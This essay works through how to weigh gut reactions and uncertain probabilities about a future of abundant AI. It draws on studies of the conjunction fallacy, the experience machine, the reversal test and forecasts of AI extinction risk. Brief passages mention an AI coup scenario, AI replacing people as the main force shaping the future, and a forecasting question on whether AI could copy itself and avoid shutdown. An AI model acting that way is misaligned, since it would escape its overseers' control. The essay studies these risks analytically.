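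Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and their average was 0.47 percent. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to believe.

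Adding a motive can also make a story seem more likely. Students ranked it as more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. A story about an AI coup may likewise seem more likely if it includes a resentful executive.

Hopeful stories have the same weakness. Suppose the grandmother's rescue depends on five things: AI designs the drug, the trials succeed, regulators approve it, the government pays for it, and she lives long enough to take it. If each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is only about 33 percent.

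An outcome can be likely even if every particular story about it is unlikely. If a democracy can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 40 percent. A skeptic who finds a weak step in one takeover scenario therefore hasn't shown that a takeover is unlikely.

People made the same mistake when money was at stake. In another experiment, students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls, and 65 percent chose a sequence that was certain to be less likely than another on the list. But when other students saw the arguments for the two sequences side by side, 76 percent recognized the correct one. This suggests that it helps to write the general outcome next to the detailed story before estimating the chance of either.

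### The case for trusting moral intuition

None of this shows that gut reactions are a bad guide to what is valuable. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, defended them in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning. He granted that repugnance is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases it expresses wisdom people can't fully put into words. Hardly anyone could give an argument that fully accounts for their horror at incest or cannibalism, and he didn't think this made the horror suspect.

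Someone who recoils at the idea of children whose closest friends are AI systems might similarly have noticed that something valuable is missing before they can say what it is.

A more modest defense treats intuitions as the data of ethics. Philosophers test moral theories against judgments about particular cases, somewhat as scientists test theories against observations. Most of us would reject a theory that allowed a ruler to torture a prisoner to entertain a large enough crowd. John Rawls recommended adjusting both principles and judgments until they fit together, a state he called *reflective equilibrium*. Any single intuition may be mistaken, but someone who rejected them all would have nothing left to argue from, since even the belief that suffering is bad seems to rest on intuition.

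I find the modest defense more convincing, because repugnance has often misled people about new or unfamiliar things. In 1958 only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people, compared with 94 percent in 2021. Kass opposed in vitro fertilization in the early 1970s, and millions of families now have children because of it. He could reply that only some repugnance is wise, but then we need something other than the feeling itself to tell which.

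### Singer's debunking argument

The philosopher Peter Singer suggests looking at where an intuition came from. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), he discusses a puzzle about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it would kill one person instead. But most would refuse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one to save five.

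Singer argues that our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence happened at close range, so people evolved a strong aversion to pushing and hitting. Nobody could kill by pulling a switch, so people evolved no such aversion to that. If this is why the two cases feel different, he says, the feeling comes from something with no moral importance, and we should give it little weight.

The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that Singer's argument itself has to rely on an intuition, namely that the difference between pushing a man and pulling a switch doesn't matter morally. Evolution also shaped our concern for our children, and few people would give that up on learning its origin. Singer's argument therefore can't discredit intuition in general, but it can still be useful when we have independent reasons to think a reaction no longer fits the circumstances.

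The claims processor might feel ashamed to live on the payment. People have long resented those who take without contributing, for the good reason that someone else had to do the extra work. If machines do all the work, nobody has to work more to support her, so her shame would be a poor reason to think that life on the payment is bad. She might also be uneasy about depending on people who don't need her. That feeling is probably just as old, but the danger it responds to would still exist, and might be greater than ever.

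Gut attraction can be debunked too. Bostrom and Ord (2006) mention in *The Reversal Test* that the human taste for sugar helped people survive when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity and diabetes. The appeal of limitless wealth and entertainment could be a similar leftover from scarcity.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have long asked whether a pleasant life would be enough. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it would believe they were really writing a great poem or falling in love. He thought people would have good reason to refuse to connect, because they want more from life than pleasant experiences. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put the scenario to people, 84 percent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

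Another philosopher, Felipe De Brigard, reversed the choice. In the version described by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man apologizes for a mix-up, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 percent chose to leave, though people who care greatly about reality should want to.

However, those participants also learned that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison. When De Brigard said nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose reality, and when he told them that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco, half did. Both figures are still far below 84 percent, so many people who refuse the machine may be refusing to leave the life they know. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also suggests that risk aversion may influence the choice.

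Preferring a familiar life can be rational. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. A woman who learned that her husband was a simulation might still want to stay with him.

Weijers tried to make the choice more neutral by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine, and 55 percent chose the machine. Of the roughly 40-point change from Nozick's version, only 12 points came from giving the stranger experience of both lives. Another 12 came from choosing for someone else, and the remaining 16 came from a description with fewer distractions. So status quo bias seems to be a real but fairly small part of the explanation.

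About a third of the people who refused Nozick's original experience machine hadn't fully accepted the terms; some, for example, worried that it might break down. As with the claims processor's payment, their apparent dislike of the offer came partly from doubt that it would work as described.

Some philosophers have tried to avoid these problems by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and the other inside the machine. Most people seem to think the real one is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the person in the real life also helps others, so people may be judging that life morally better even if it is no better for the person living it.

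I think these experiments weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it, since about half the participants still chose reality when staying in the machine would have preserved the life they knew. In a world with abundant AI, people who had grown up without jobs might be as reluctant to start office work as office workers are to give up their careers. If each group would prefer what it already has, neither group's reluctance is much evidence of which life is better.

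### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

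Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount happens to be best. Most amounts aren't the best possible, so without an explanation we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. People who would dislike a safe way to make everyone smarter rarely want to make everyone less intelligent.

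For abundant AI, we could ask about the share of work that machines do. The claims processor doesn't want that share to rise. If she also doesn't want it to fall to the point where her family washes its clothes by hand and she copies out insurance records with a pen, she should explain why today's share is right.

She has a fairly good answer. Less automation would make her family poorer, but full automation would take away the leverage people have because employers and governments need them. Something in between could therefore be best. But this doesn't show that today's level of automation is best, and she might still benefit if machines did a little more.

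Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to include the best amount. Moving from today's economy to abundant AI would be a very large change, so the test is more useful against someone who opposes every small step than against someone who opposes the whole transition.

It can also be reasonable to keep an imperfect arrangement because changing it would be too expensive or disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States adopting the metric system, which may be better but not by enough to justify the switch. They reply that people go through the transition once, while the benefits can last forever. That is less comforting when the hardship of a transition lasts for most of a lifetime, as it did for many British workers in the industrial revolution.

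Irreversibility is another good reason to favor the present. Suppose an irreversible change has a 60 percent chance of making life 10 points better and a 40 percent chance of making it 10 points worse. Its expected value is 2 points. Now suppose a trial in a few regions would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce any gain to 9 points. People would go ahead only if the trial went well, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 9, or 5.4 points. But if they could undo a bad change after losing only 1 point, trying it immediately would be worth 5.6 points, so they should not wait. The present is equally imperfect in both cases, so waiting is better in the first only because the change can't be undone.

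Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*, which helps separate bias from concern about the downsides of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply makes everyone less intelligent, and a safe treatment restores what they have lost. Years later the poison disappears. Few people would put it back to avoid becoming smarter than they were originally.

A similar test for AI might start with an illness that leaves most adults too tired to work, so society builds machines to do their jobs. Then everyone recovers. Should people shut down the machines to get the jobs back? The machines are already the status quo, so dislike of novelty can't be someone's only reason for shutting them down. Someone who would keep the machines should ask why they object to building them today.

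Supporters of rapid change can have the opposite bias, liking things because they are new. Someone who would rather have abundant AI in five years than in twenty could ask whether they would want it next week. If they think that is too soon, their reasons may also count against five years.

### How much a feeling should change one's mind

Suppose someone thinks a proposed future is equally likely to be good or bad, then hears a full description of it and feels alarmed. How much the alarm should change their estimate depends on how often bad futures would alarm them and how often good ones would.

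If they would feel alarmed by 70 percent of bad futures and 60 percent of good ones, the probability that this one is bad becomes

0.7/(0.7 + 0.6) = 54%

The alarm has told them very little, because they would probably have felt it anyway. If they would feel alarmed by only 20 percent of good futures, the probability rises to

0.7/(0.7 + 0.2) = 78%

By the same reasoning, the probability of a bad future falls to 43 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second if they don't feel alarmed.

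Nobody knows the true percentages, but if Karnofsky is right about how someone from 300 years ago would react to modern life, vague horror at a very different future is probably common even when that future is good. A specific alarm may be more informative. If the claims processor is uneasy because nobody could remove the people who control her income, she is reacting to something that should be less common in good futures than strangeness is.

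Other people's alarm adds less evidence when it comes from a shared source. In the first case, ten people who were alarmed for independent reasons would raise the probability to 82 percent. But if all ten were reacting to the same film, they might add hardly anything to what one of them could tell us.

Excitement about AI after a sales pitch is also weak evidence that its future will be good, because companies that sell AI try to make that future sound attractive whether or not it will be.

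### Questioning one's own reaction

The claims processor could examine her reaction with a pen and paper:

1. Write down the feeling and what causes it. She writes, "I'd hate to live on the payment, because they could cut it." She does this again a week later without looking at her first answer. Kahneman and Klein note that people often judge the same case differently on separate occasions, so she shouldn't rely on a feeling that keeps changing.
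2. Separate the prediction from the value judgment, by imagining that nobody could ever cut the payment and noticing how much of the dread remains.
3. Check the prediction. She asks who has experience with that kind of event, and looks up how often governments have cut similar payments. She estimates the chance of a cut for any reason before she considers a particular story about one. She also lists the benefits and risks separately, so that her view of one doesn't settle the other.
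4. Reverse the value judgment. She imagines that she grew up on the payment and that someone now offers her a job processing claims for 40 hours a week. If she would turn it down, she may be attached to her present life mainly because it is familiar. If she would take it, she tries to say what the job would give her, and whether she could get it some other way.
5. Estimate how often she would feel the same about a future that turned out well. If the answer is "nearly always", the feeling should hardly change her mind.
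6. Imagine that it is 2045 and she was completely wrong, and spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar exercise, called a *premortem*, for teams that are about to start a project, because people think of more problems when they imagine that the plan has already failed. If she finds a reason that she can check now, such as whether one official could veto the payment, she should check it before relying on the feeling.

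## How to weigh speculative outcomes when evidence is thin

Even after questioning her reaction, the claims processor may not know whether a rapid transition is worth the risk, and may have to vote on it anyway. Philosophers, statisticians and lawyers have proposed several rules for choices like this, and an invented example makes them easier to compare.

Suppose a country must choose between two paths. The slow path is sure to make life 40 points better. The fast path makes life 100 points better if it goes well, but with probability p it ends in a disaster that makes life V points worse. The fast path has the higher expected value if

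100 × (1 − p) − V × p > 40

So p has to be below 60/(100 + V).

| Loss in a disaster (V) | The fast path is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |

Someone might set V at 100 for a severe depression, 1,000 for a lasting dictatorship and 10,000 for extinction. No measurement could confirm those figures, because they depend partly on how much people care about freedom or future generations.

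Nobody can measure p either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) reports a 2022 tournament's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 percent and the median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. If V is 10,000, the expert should choose the slow path and the superforecaster the fast one. If V is 1,000, both should choose the fast path, but the quarter of experts who put the risk at 12 percent or more should still choose the slow one. Bostrom's and Jones's models are more detailed, but they need the same kinds of inputs.

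The calculation also fails if p and V describe different disasters. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or just over $100 billion in damage, less than half a percent of a year's US output. Combining that 10 percent with the V for extinction would badly overstate the danger.

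### Trusting weak estimates less

One response is to keep using expected value but stop taking rough estimates literally. Karnofsky argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he was helping to run. He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate gets a similar result by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

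The general method starts from a *prior*, meaning what someone would expect before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, and a new estimate has an error with standard deviation e. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

estimate/(1 + e²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 8 if its error is 0.5, but only 0.4 if its error is 5. Amodei worked out the mathematics for the post.

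Agreement between estimates counts most when the estimates are independent, as with other people's alarm. Four independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 5, have a combined error of 2.5, so the adjusted figure rises from 0.4 to 1.4.

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives another reason for caution. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, although the chosen option is worth 0.

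A similar problem arises when several companies can each launch a powerful AI without the others' consent, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will launch is 41 percent. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that sufficiently rational agents can correct for this without communicating, as careful bidders do in an auction. A company that finds a launch only just worthwhile should therefore hold back.

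Adjusting an estimate still requires a prior, and people can disagree about the prior as much as about the estimate. In the invented example, someone who thinks p is 1 percent and V is 1,000 values the fast path at 89. Suppose this estimate has an error of 100 and the prior has a standard deviation of 50. If the prior mean is 0, because most grand plans achieve little, the estimate shrinks to 18 and the slow path wins. If the prior mean is 50, because past technologies have mostly made life better, the estimate shrinks only to 58 and the fast path wins.

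The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed with adjusting estimates but objected that some extreme cases don't fit this kind of distribution. With the original prior, an estimate of 50 with an error of 5 shrinks to 1.9. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the event belongs to a different class, with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, the estimate stays at almost 50, because such a high figure would be nearly impossible for an ordinary event.

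*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives a good example of a misleading prior. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." All his experience was with ordinary explosives.

### Avoiding the worst case

The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, without using priors or probabilities. The slow path's worst result is a gain of 40 and the fast path's is a loss of V, so maximin favors the slow path whether p is 30 percent or one in a billion. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid driving to a hospital for a checkup, because the drive could end in a fatal crash.

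The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a limited version of the maximin rule in his 2020 article "Maximin". He thinks the rule can make sense for regulators when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding it doesn't require too great a sacrifice. The first two conditions may well hold for AI. The third is harder to meet, since slowing AI could mean giving up treatments that would save many millions of lives.

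Sunstein has also criticized strong forms of the *precautionary principle*, under which governments should act against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Regulation creates risks too, so a government that had to avoid every serious risk could neither act nor refrain from acting. This problem doesn't appear in the invented example because the slow path there is safe. Suppose the slow path instead had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that faster AI would have prevented. If the harm from the pandemic would be slightly greater than V, the maximin choice switches to the fast path, although the example has hardly changed.

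### Doing tolerably well whatever the risk is

People usually know something about a probability. Someone who is sure only that p is below 20 percent can choose the fast path if V is 100. *Robust decision-making*, a method that RAND researchers developed for long-term planning, uses partial knowledge like this. Planners test each option against many models of the future and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them.

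Suppose the country could also take a guarded path, which combines fast development with strict audits and an income law ready in advance. This path gains 80 points if all goes well and loses 100 in a disaster, where the fast path would lose 1,000. The table shows the expected value of each path for three estimates of p.

| Chance of disaster | Slow path | Guarded path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|---|
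| 0.12% | 40 | 80 | 99 |
| 3% | 40 | 75 | 67 |
| 20% | 40 | 44 | −120 |

The guarded path is at most 19 points behind the best option, compared with up to 59 for the slow path and 164 for the fast path. People who disagree about p might therefore still agree on the guarded path.

They would first have to agree on which models to test. At the 99 percent risk that some supporters of a ban expect, the guarded path has an expected value of −98, which is 138 points below the slow path's. Adding that single row makes the slow path the robust choice. A guarded path this good may also not exist. If the safeguards prevented only a tenth of the damage instead of nine tenths, the guarded path's expected value at a 20 percent risk would be −116, almost as bad as having no safeguards.

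### Keeping options open

When a change is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile, as in the earlier example of a trial in a few regions. Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later *option value*.

Suppose p is 10 percent and V is 1,000. The fast path is then worth −10 and the slow path 40. Now suppose the country can wait, run tests, and take the fast path only if it looks safe. The delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90. If the tests catch every disaster and raise no false alarms, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85, which is more than twice what either path is worth without the tests.

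Real tests will miss some disasters. If the tests catch 80 percent of disasters, waiting is worth 64. If they catch less than about 57 percent, the country would do better to stay on the slow path permanently, because passing the tests would give it false confidence.

Waiting can also remove options. A rival may take the lead, or an industry that grew during the delay may become too powerful to regulate. People who die in the meantime have no options left. Option value therefore supports delay only if the country will learn something useful and can still act on it.

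### When good reasons point both ways

"Cluelessness", a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. In the first, we have no reason to think an act's unknown effects are more likely to make the world better than worse, so we can reasonably ignore them. Helping a stranger across the road, for instance, might change whom the stranger meets, and so which people are born centuries later. In the second, harder kind, we have good reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. For example, slowing AI would give safety researchers more time, but it might also put a less careful government in the lead.

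Being clueless in this second way is different from being indifferent. If two jobs are equally good, an extra $100 a year for one of them should settle the choice. But suppose that V is 1,000 and someone can say only that p is between 0.12 and 20 percent. Raising the slow path from 40 points to 41 lowers the break-even risk from 5.5 to 5.4 percent, which is still within that range, so it doesn't help them choose.

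In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends ways to express uncertainty other than as a single probability. One is to give two numbers, *belief* (how strongly the evidence supports an outcome) and *plausibility* (how far the evidence leaves it open). For rolling a six with a fair die, both are one in six. If someone may have loaded the die in an unknown way, belief could be 0 percent and plausibility 100 percent. Giving one in six for both dice would hide this difference.

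People who admit they are clueless about the outcome still have to choose, and a government that does nothing in effect accepts whatever AI companies do next. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education program at the University of Texas, finds the evidence too thin for an informed utilitarian judgment about continuing AI development at its current speed. It then urges everyone to weigh the available evidence carefully, but people who are clueless don't know how to weigh it.

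Whether someone is clueless about which path to take also depends on the stakes. If V is 100, someone who can only narrow p down to between 0.12 and 20 percent should still take the fast path.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk from AI are so unreliable that governments shouldn't base policy on them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

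1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept.
2. To justify a probability, a forecaster needs similar past cases or a well-supported theory. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts. Extinction from AI has neither.
3. Without those, a forecaster can appeal only to a good record on other questions.
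4. Such a record says almost nothing about rare events.

They support the last step with a thought experiment. Two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never says less than 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. So a forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could still have an excellent record.

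They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. They say this criticism is less justified for forecasts about benchmarks or the economy, which people can check within a few years.

The usual reply is that refusing to give a number still implies one. If V is 1,000, a government that takes the fast path is acting as if p were below 5.5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies about 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is another probability judgment.

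Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that numerical forecasts let others hold forecasters accountable. Someone who said in 2022 that AI "might" soon win a mathematics medal could not have been proved wrong, whatever happened. Hickman discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus.

Nobody can avoid the issue, as the reply says, but that doesn't make the published numbers reliable. Officials can also choose between the two paths without a precise estimate. When V is 1,000, they need to argue only about whether p is above or below 5.5 percent. That may still be impossible to settle, but it is a much narrower question than the exact risk.

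Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One commenter asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Requiring both would be a fairer test of robustness, and a ban on restricting AI might fail it.

### Two months of argument

If better arguments could settle p, people who spent weeks exchanging them should end up with closer estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) describes a test of this. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent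 31.

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10 percent. At the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

The two groups disagreed less about whether advanced AI would arrive than about what would happen next. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

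Skeptics also started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the view that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Worried participants put more trust in long theoretical arguments, while skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Nielsen suspects that training plays a part in such disputes. His impression is that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much undiscovered power the physical world may hold, while economists have a better feeling for scarcity. If so, that would explain why months of debate can't replace years of experience.

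Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for it and helped find the worried participants. But the lack of change in beliefs isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their critics. About 34 percent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

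The two groups might still agree about policy, even though one group's risk estimate is more than 160 times the other's. The worried group should prefer the slow path once V is above 200, and the skeptics only once it is above about 50,000. So both should choose the fast path if V is 100, but they would disagree if V is 1,000.

Waiting for evidence may not do much to settle the disagreement between the two groups. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030, such as whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep options open until the experts agree, though tests could still be useful if one group turned out to be badly wrong.

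### How the forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored the first 38. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon from the air, so they hadn't underestimated technology in general.

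Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The scores are a good reason to expect faster AI progress than the skeptics did, but a government can't use them to choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent as the probability of extinction.

Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate and sometimes too low. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. But the forecasters underestimated performance on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year would take a human expert. The median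 expert said 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

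Even a perfect record on ordinary questions might not help much in choosing between the two paths. A government needs to know how the risk would change if it slowed AI down, and Alexander says that, about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on such "what if" questions. The institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play again, which they can't do with history.

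### Where gut intuition comes in

Karnofsky gives gut intuition the most explicit role, using it to set the prior. He thinks his brain draws on far more experience than he could list, so a formula that includes only what he can name and justify may be less accurate than his gut. He admits that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants to believe, so he proposes stating the intuition openly and letting other people challenge it. That works better for charities, where he had seen many promising estimates fail under scrutiny, than for abundant AI, where nobody has had comparable practice.

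The other rules also rely on intuition, but less openly. In expected value calculations, p and V often come from intuition but look more scientific than they are. Maximin needs no probabilities, but someone still has to decide which disasters are realistic enough to consider. Robust decision-making depends on which models people take seriously and what they find tolerable. Option value depends least on intuition, because whether a law can be repealed or a test catches known faults is partly a matter of fact. If people are truly clueless, a gut feeling might break the tie, but they would have little reason to trust it more than a coin toss.

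Intuition is more likely to help with V than with p, because V depends partly on what people value. The claims processor could work out her V by asking how much risk she would accept. Suppose she would refuse the fast path at a 1 percent chance of disaster but take it at 0.1 percent. Her V is then between 5,900 and 59,900. If she had earlier said that a disaster would be only ten times as bad as success would be good, her V would be 1,000, and she should accept any risk below 5.5 percent. She would have to revise one of those judgments, and she couldn't work out which from the arithmetic alone.
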